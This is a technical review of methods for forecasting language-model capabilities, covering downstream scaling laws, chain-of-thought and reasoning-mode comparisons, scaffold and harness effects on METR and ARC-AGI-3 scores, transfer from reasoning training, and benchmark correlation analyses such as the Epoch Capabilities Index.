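Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the second step, from loss to task performance, follows a simple law. They reanalyzed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models at different scales on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. On only 18 of the tasks (39%) was the score close to a straight-line function of the loss after a simple transformation, such as taking the loss's exponential. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too noisily or had no clear trend. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and did not measure prediction errors, so we can't infer from the 39% how many tasks someone could forecast to within, say, 5 points.

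Measuring loss on different text can reverse a comparison between models. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better than models trained on the C4 dataset that had the same loss on C4 text. When the loss was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models did better. The format of the test can also affect the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction as the loss fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson and colleagues' results. The two groups used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices.

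Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found much more regular behaviour when they controlled the training themselves. At Apple, they did 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For their main test, every model had the same design, the same mixture of training text and 20 tokens of text per parameter. They predicted accuracy directly from compute:

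$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This formula has the same form as OpenAI's for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues rescaled $Q$ so that random guessing scores zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a model scores 20%, ten times the compute raises the score to 36%, a hundred times to 53% and a thousand times to 67%.

They fitted $A$ and $\alpha$ to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points across the 12 benchmarks. It was smallest on SciQ, a science test, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score because the models still solved few problems.

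In a separate comparison of methods, Krajewski and colleagues found that going through the loss made predictions worse.

| Method | Average error on larger runs | Fit to smaller runs ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to accuracy, power law | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Compute to accuracy, with one break | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Compute to loss to accuracy, straight line | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
| Compute to loss to accuracy, S-shaped curve | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

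Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step methods had larger errors because the second step amplifies mistakes made in the first. The curve with a break, from Caballero and colleagues, fitted the small runs best but predicted the larger ones slightly less accurately than the simpler law did.

These results are compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably, because the two studies set different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues kept tasks where models never improved. They also counted a task as irregular if its scores followed an S-shaped curve, because such curves are hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues' formula allows for that shape.

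The training data matter too. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance, although the law still fitted eight other tests. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that loss corresponds to capability across model sizes and architectures as long as the training data stay the same. But differences in training data can't be the whole explanation, because Lourie and colleagues found irregular curves even among models trained on the same text.

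Krajewski and colleagues' law can help a company predict its next model's score on a test it already uses, but it is less useful for predicting performance on one task from performance on another, because each benchmark has its own $A$ and $\alpha$.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to predicting across tasks, using a neural network trained on the accuracy curves of many openly available models. The network's average error was 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it also worked on tasks that were not in its training data. However, it still uses scores that models have already achieved on each new task. The shapes of accuracy curves seem to transfer between tasks better than the accuracy levels do.

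### Knowledge and code need different models

Predicting scores from compute alone also leaves out how the compute is split between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations can train a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or one of 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss is called the compute optimum.

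Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that this optimum differs between skills. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. They measured the models' loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks. At the same budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code. Roberts and colleagues noticed this difference on one group of datasets and confirmed it on another. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

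The difference between factual questions and code could have come from the training text, which was 58% factual documents and only 20% code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to more than 80% and the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%. Raising either share increased the best model size for the corresponding task. But at equal shares, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code. They had enough compute to run this test only at the smallest budget, where the choice of text for measuring loss also changed the estimated best model size by more than 30%. At the three largest budgets, that choice still changed the estimate by more than 10%. They also used only code to represent reasoning, and other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

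If companies start training smaller models on more text, code should therefore improve more than factual knowledge for the same compute. A forecaster who relied on the old relation between code scores and knowledge scores would then expect too much of the new models' knowledge. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by keeping the number of tokens per parameter fixed. They also tried a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

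$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The formula's average error was 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit because they were larger or used the most text per parameter. The formula can represent the difference between knowledge and code, but only if the forecaster estimates all four constants for each benchmark.

### A fixed solution method

All of these experiments make models larger while keeping the way they solve a task mostly fixed. Krajewski and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They acknowledge that later training stages can change the scores.

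They did allow for one change of method, letting a model make several attempts at each programming problem. A formula with terms for compute and the number of attempts predicted pass rates on HumanEval with an average error of 2.8 points. This works because the number of attempts can grow gradually, so a forecaster can fit a curve to results from a few attempts and extend it to many. Forecasters had no similar series of small steps to extrapolate from before anyone had trained a reasoning model.

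Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested whether the relation between pretraining compute and scores lasts as methods change in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether newer models scored within that limit. On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models above the limit was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the limit kept rising for the same amount of compute.

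For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on those mathematics problems rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases may come from training small models on more text, because this comparison holds the number of parameters fixed but not the compute.

Zhang and colleagues also compared models before and after the later stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. The comparison can't separate the effect of training in step-by-step reasoning from that of other improvements, such as better data. But an experiment that scaled up only pretrained models could have predicted the knowledge scores quite well and still missed much of the gain in mathematics.

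## Experiments that change how a model solves a task

Giving a model the same questions with and without a new method shows how much the method adds. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) put a few example problems in the prompt, either with the answers alone or with the steps leading to them as well. Including the steps raised the score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. Much smaller models gained nothing or got worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but wrong.

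Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their steps on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark they had built from tasks where earlier models scored below the average human rater. On several of these tasks, scores hardly changed with model size when models answered directly, but rose with size when models wrote out their steps. A forecaster who extended the flat direct-answer trends would have predicted no progress at any scale.

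Some performance trends changed direction without a change of method. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and other Google researchers looked at eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. They added PaLM, which used about five times the training compute of the largest model previously tested, and performance on six of the tasks rose again. GPT-4 later showed the same reversal on the hindsight neglect task. Giving the models worked examples and having them write out their steps improved the trends further. A change in a trend's direction therefore doesn't prove that models have started solving the task differently.

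### Where written steps help

Many of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard are about logic or algorithms, so its results can't show how much chain of thought helps in general. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

| Kind of task | Average gain from chain of thought |
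|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
| All other tasks | 0.7 points |

The researchers then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought raised scores by as much as 41.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 66.9 points on GSM8K. It made little or no difference on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

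Sprague and colleagues explain this by splitting a problem into a plan (turning the question into equations, for example) and its execution (solving them). Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, but models did even better when they wrote only the plan and passed it to a symbolic solver, a program that works out the answer by fixed rules. A tool can therefore further improve performance on the same tasks that chain of thought already helps, but no such solver exists for commonsense questions.

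These comparisons use the same model and questions, but a chain of thought takes more inference compute because it is longer than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair test would use as much compute on direct answers, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts. That might eliminate the 0.7-point gain on other tasks. Their study also covers reasoning steps that a prompt elicits, mostly on questions with short answers. Models since trained to reason might gain on a wider range of tasks.

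### Reasoning switched on and off

Several newer models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes in one model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, using character-level operations on text. With one worked example in the prompt, the Qwen model did better overall with reasoning off, and reasoning made it worse at recognising palindromes. Gemma scored essentially the same in both modes on four tasks, but its scores on those tasks were already close to perfect, so reasoning had little room to help.

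The gain from reasoning can also depend on difficulty among tasks of the same kind. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared the modes on sentiment classification. Reasoning improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons on GoEmotions, which requires models to distinguish many emotions, but lowered them in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks.

Reasoning can help or hurt a model on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want, depending on the test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models had a clear advantage on the ToMBench benchmark, but on ToMATO, non-reasoning models beat reasoning models from the same series in every comparison. A forecaster who treated theory of mind as one kind of task would therefore draw opposite conclusions about reasoning from these two benchmarks.

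Whether reasoning appears to help also depends on the metric. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) asked three models to predict how individual people had answered survey questions. Reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and made predictions between 3 and 21 times slower. But when the models had the most information about each person, reasoning strengthened the correlation between predicted and actual answers in every comparison. The highest correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.59.

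Other studies compare separately trained versions of a model, so the training differs as well as the length of the answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared five pairs of such versions and found that the reasoning versions did better on tasks that need extended reasoning but not on pattern matching. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar split in a larger benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench. More reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but it adds little or nothing in 72 of the benchmark's domains, such as simple factual retrieval.

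Two years after Sprague and colleagues' study, the pattern they found still broadly holds for models trained to reason. But most of the newer tests use open models of about 30 billion parameters or fewer. They also mostly use short questions, and long projects may give reasoning more chances to help, such as by catching an error before it ruins the rest of the work.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are a poor measure for comparing a method's value across tasks, because ten points may take far more progress on one test than on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore used the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor $G$ by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement with the old method:

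$$Q_{\text{old}}(G \cdot C) = Q_{\text{new}}(C)$$

Here $C$ is the model's actual training compute and $Q$ is its score. In their analysis of scaffolds, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report that Davidson and colleagues found gains of 10 to 100 for some techniques. One was LATS, a scaffold that lets an agent explore several courses of action before choosing one. Its gain was about 10.

Sprague and colleagues' averages show how much the gain can differ between task families. On symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks together, chain of thought raised the average score from 45.5% to 56.9%. On all other tasks, the score went from 56.1% to 56.8%. Suppose that scores follow the power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, $-\log Q = A/C^{\alpha}$, with an $\alpha$ of 0.2. The compute-equivalent gain is then

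$$G = \left(\frac{\log Q_{\text{old}}}{\log Q_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This gives 5.3 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, they would be 28 and 1.2. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for these mixtures of tasks, so the numbers are only an illustration. But both values of $\alpha$ give a substantial gain in the first group and very little in the second.

The gain may also change as models grow. In the invented example, where written steps help with mathematics but not recall, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations scores 18% in mathematics by writing steps. A model that answers directly needs about three times the compute to match it. At $10^{25}$ operations, the stepwise score is 82%, and matching it with direct answers takes about 300 times the compute. For recall, the gain is 1 at both sizes. A forecaster who applied the first gain of 3 to all later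 models and tasks would underestimate the gain in mathematics at $10^{25}$ operations and overestimate the gain in recall.

$G$ has no finite value on tasks where direct answers do not improve with scale, such as several in BIG-Bench Hard, because no amount of extra training compute would make direct answers as accurate as those with written steps. $G$ also excludes the cost of using the method, so a scaffold with a gain of 10 might still not be worth using if it makes every answer a hundred times more expensive.

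### Tools and scaffolds

A better scaffold could lengthen METR's time horizons without a better model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR normally uses two simpler scaffolds. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and act again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one the model rates highest.

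METR kept the model and the tasks fixed, changed the scaffold, and recalculated each horizon on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

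The result suggests that the recent growth of METR's horizons doesn't depend much on which of these scaffolds METR chose. However, METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work along the way, whereas METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also thinks that small changes to how it ran the two products could moderately improve their results.

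Scaffolds made a larger difference in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for 18 models on benchmarks in programming, web browsing and science. Many of the models were run with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold could reduce the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of up to about 100. One specialist scaffold improved every model's results on ScienceAgentBench, but on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, a specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

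Because of these uneven effects, the order of the models also depended on the scaffold. It stayed much the same on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks. Since the order can change even when the tasks stay the same, a ranking obtained with one scaffold is weak evidence of how the models will rank on different tasks with another scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues call their study a first pass. They mostly compare specialist scaffolds with one general scaffold, and they test most of the specialist scaffolds on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from that of the tasks.

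The largest difference between two scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the September 2026 model with two scaffolds. With the Standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

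| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The model and the games were the same, so the 36-point difference comes from how much of its earlier work the model could keep. The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, changes the reasoning effort as well as the harness. Raising the effort from none to the maximum added 27 points with the Standard harness but only 2 with the Provider Adapter, where the score was already close to the top.

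OpenAI had found a similar effect in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score on the public games rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a high score and does not give separate scores for the two settings, but its explanation is plausible. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

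METR's result and ARC Prize's are compatible. METR replaced one working scaffold with another, while ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in whether the model keeps the reasoning that OpenAI trained it to rely on. Changing the scaffold may help a great deal if the old one lacked something essential, and only a little otherwise. The effect should also depend on the task, because an agent needs memory to learn a game over hundreds of moves but not to answer a single exam question.

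Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a trend look much steeper than it is. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run code. The model built separate tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

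### Does reasoning training help with other tasks?

A company can also permanently change how a model solves tasks by training it to reason. Most of this training uses mathematics and code. If it teaches general habits, such as checking one's work, it should also help with other tasks, and a jump in mathematics scores would be a sign of progress on them.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many had improved in mathematics without improving elsewhere. Because these models differed in size, data and design, the researchers then trained a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it learned from its own attempts.

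| Average score on four tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone thus improved all three groups, while supervised fine-tuning damaged skills such as following instructions and answering conversational questions. But the average for other reasoning combines gains of very different sizes. On ACPBench, a planning test, the reinforcement-learning model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and fine-tuned models also scored above 65%. These gains were probably so large partly because the base model had not answered the questions in the way the test expected. The reinforcement-learning model gained 10.9 points in programming and only 2.6 on HeadQA, a test of medical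 knowledge.

The contrast between the two kinds of training depended on how long the training lasted. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the poor transfer when they fine-tuned the same base model with one pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions. When they continued for eight passes, performance on several other tasks first fell and then recovered to above its starting level. By the end, the model's score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench's programming problems.

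Ren and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the mathematics or from the reasoning. Training on only the short written solutions, with the long reasoning removed, raised the score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 14.7% to 17.0%, while training on the full solutions raised it to 66.0%. They then trained the model on long reasoning about Countdown, a simple game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, and it scored 41.7% on AIME and 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. This suggests that habits such as backtracking and checking an answer carried over from the game. Weaker models gained much less from the same data and tended to imitate the length of the reasoning without its benefits. The training also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

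Whether reinforcement learning on one kind of task improves performance on another depends on what the model has already learned, according to Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They improved little at solving logic puzzles, predicting program output and answering questions about tables unless the training included problems of the same kind.

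Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen so much mathematics, code and science in pretraining that almost any reasoning training could draw out this knowledge. Other researchers' finding that Qwen models' mathematics scores improved even with random rewards supports this. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains improved scores on hard tests such as AIME much less than on easy ones. Training on harder mathematics problems raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but reduced the score on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

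Mathematics scores can also give the wrong ranking for other tasks. The 32-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME, compared with 34.9% for the Guru model, which Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains. On zebra puzzles, which involve matching people to houses from a list of clues, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the Guru model scored 45.2%. The Guru training data included such puzzles.

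In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less transfer. They compared 18 models that had gone through reinforcement learning with the models they were trained from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains of the training data and fell by an average of 3.19 points in others. In a controlled experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems of one kind. Training on either mathematics or code helped with the other, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy questions, however, did help with mathematics and code.

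Differences in the starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Huan et al. and Cheng et al. began with models that had only been pretrained. Such models improve a great deal when they first learn to reason through a question. Hu et al. excluded them and started with models that could already follow instructions and, in several cases, reason. Developers of today's leading models are also building on systems that can already reason, so the smaller, less even gains in Hu et al. may better indicate what further training will do.

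In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to tasks without a correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts and varied both the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
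|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Yin and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics raised its programming score by 24 points and left its science score unchanged. It also raised the conversation score, but only to half the level that training on conversation achieved. The two trained models score almost the same in mathematics and programming, so nobody could predict the difference in conversation from those scores. The researchers used another language model to judge the conversations, but the difference remained when they corrected for response length and formatting.

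All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and their findings differ in detail. For instance, Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics improved easily after training in other domains, whereas *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates statistical guarantees for accuracy, found that mathematics was the most useful domain to train on but the hardest to improve by training on others. Transfer between mathematics and code is the most consistent finding. Evidence for transfer to knowledge-heavy or open-ended work is weaker, and the size of that transfer is hard to predict.

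This affects METR's suite too, because its tasks resemble the ones that companies train on. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that a company can use any automatically gradable task for reinforcement learning. A benchmark made of such tasks would overestimate performance on real work unless its tasks were more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and he thinks that would be hard to achieve.

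### How much of the progress is inference compute?

Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that reasoning models have improved mostly because they write more. He separated the gain a reasoning model shows when it writes about as much as its predecessor from the extra gain when it writes at length, and found that the extra gain was larger. Longer answers add to the cost of every task, whereas training is paid for once. If Ord is right, continuing the trend will require ever more expensive answers, and the best scores will overstate what is affordable for routine work.

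Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe the same period more optimistically. During 2025, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. They write that such improvements came largely without larger training runs, and infer that developers will probably find further clever techniques. But such progress could come from better training or from longer answers, so these scores can't settle Ord's question.

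Falling prices can offset the extra cost of a new method. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms typically cut the price about tenfold a year. At that rate, a method that makes answers 20 times more expensive would fall to the old method's original price in about 16 months. The extra cost would then only delay the method's use, unless each further improvement required another large increase in spending.

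More reasoning doesn't always make a task more expensive, either. With ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra cost about half as much at maximum effort as with no reasoning effort, and it scored 27 points higher. Agents that think longer before each move may waste fewer moves. In predicting survey answers, reasoning slowed Qwen 3 by a factor of 21 and changed its accuracy by no more than 2 points. The effect of extra inference compute on performance therefore has to be measured separately for each task family. A trend in the best scores, regardless of cost, may combine better models with higher spending in proportions that differ between families.

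## Correlations between benchmark scores across models

Controlled experiments mostly use small or medium-sized models. To study the leading models, researchers collect published scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do best at programming also tend to do best at mathematics and science questions, those columns will be positively correlated.

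A rank correlation compares how two benchmarks order the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Principal component analysis uses all the benchmarks at once. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. An item response model estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

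A high rank correlation between two benchmarks means that models rank in a similar order on both, but it does not show whether their scores are similar or improve at similar rates. The correlation can be 1 even if scores range from 10% to 90% on one benchmark and only from 10% to 14% on the other.

### The case for one ability

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, with at least five models in common per pair, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories.

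These figures are easier to interpret as the chance that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better. If scores have a bell-shaped distribution, benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.79 agree about 80% of the time and those with 0.68 about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. So knowing which of two models is better at mathematics helps a forecaster predict which is better at coding almost as much as it helps predict which will score higher on another mathematics test.

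In 1904 Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and proposed general intelligence as the cause. Several researchers have since applied principal component analysis, or the closely related factor analysis, to language models' scores. Early studies include those by Ilić, who later worked with Gignac, and by Burnell and colleagues. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did a similar analysis in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. More recent studies include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

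| Study | Scores analysed | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić | Two public leaderboards | One factor, 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues | HELM, a broad collection of tests | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | One factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | First component, nearly 80%; first three, 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% |
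| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component, 90% |

The shares are not directly comparable, because they depend on how many benchmarks a study includes. If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

For unrelated benchmarks, the formula gives the first component 20% of the variance when there are five benchmarks and 2.5% when there are 40. With a correlation of 0.7, the shares are 76% and 71%. The number of benchmarks therefore can't explain why so many studies find a first component above 60%. The choice of models and benchmarks may explain why Burnell and colleagues needed three factors and others needed only one.

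### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one ability accounts for most of the variation, a single number can summarise a model. The ECI uses a method developed by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

This is the item response formula applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Capability $C_m$ replaces ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$.

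Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one connect the two. If they score much lower on the new benchmark, the fit gives it a higher difficulty. Researchers can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with one tested only on the new one.

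Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. This version doesn't use release dates or training compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the top or bottom contain little information about ability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

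The same gain on the index can correspond to very different gains on two benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope (0.21 versus 0.08). When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

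Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and its individual benchmarks, with correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations are unsurprising because each benchmark is an input to the index.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare rates of progress, because the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Even if mathematics were improving twice as fast as software over the long run, the two indices would still rise together. The indices can show a model's relative strengths. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than expected from its other scores.

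### From general capability to time horizons

Ho and colleagues also used capability to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest. With the horizon $h$ in minutes, the result was

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

and the $R^2$ was 0.85, so capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula gives it a horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.

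Most single benchmarks predicted horizons less well. Among the 18 with enough data, the median $R^2$ was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, had a negative $R^2$, meaning that guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. One unusual model can distort a fit to so few points, but the result shows that a benchmark on the same subject as METR's tasks isn't necessarily the best predictor of performance on them.

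The formula also converts growth in capability into growth in horizons. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, so their horizons should grow each year by a factor of

$$e^{\,3.69 \times 0.55} \approx 7.6$$

which means a doubling every $12\ln 2/(3.69 \times 0.55) \approx 4.1$ months. Ho and colleagues' main text gives around five months and their footnote about four. Their 95% confidence interval for the growth in capability, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times between 5.0 and 3.4 months, without counting the uncertainty in the 3.69.

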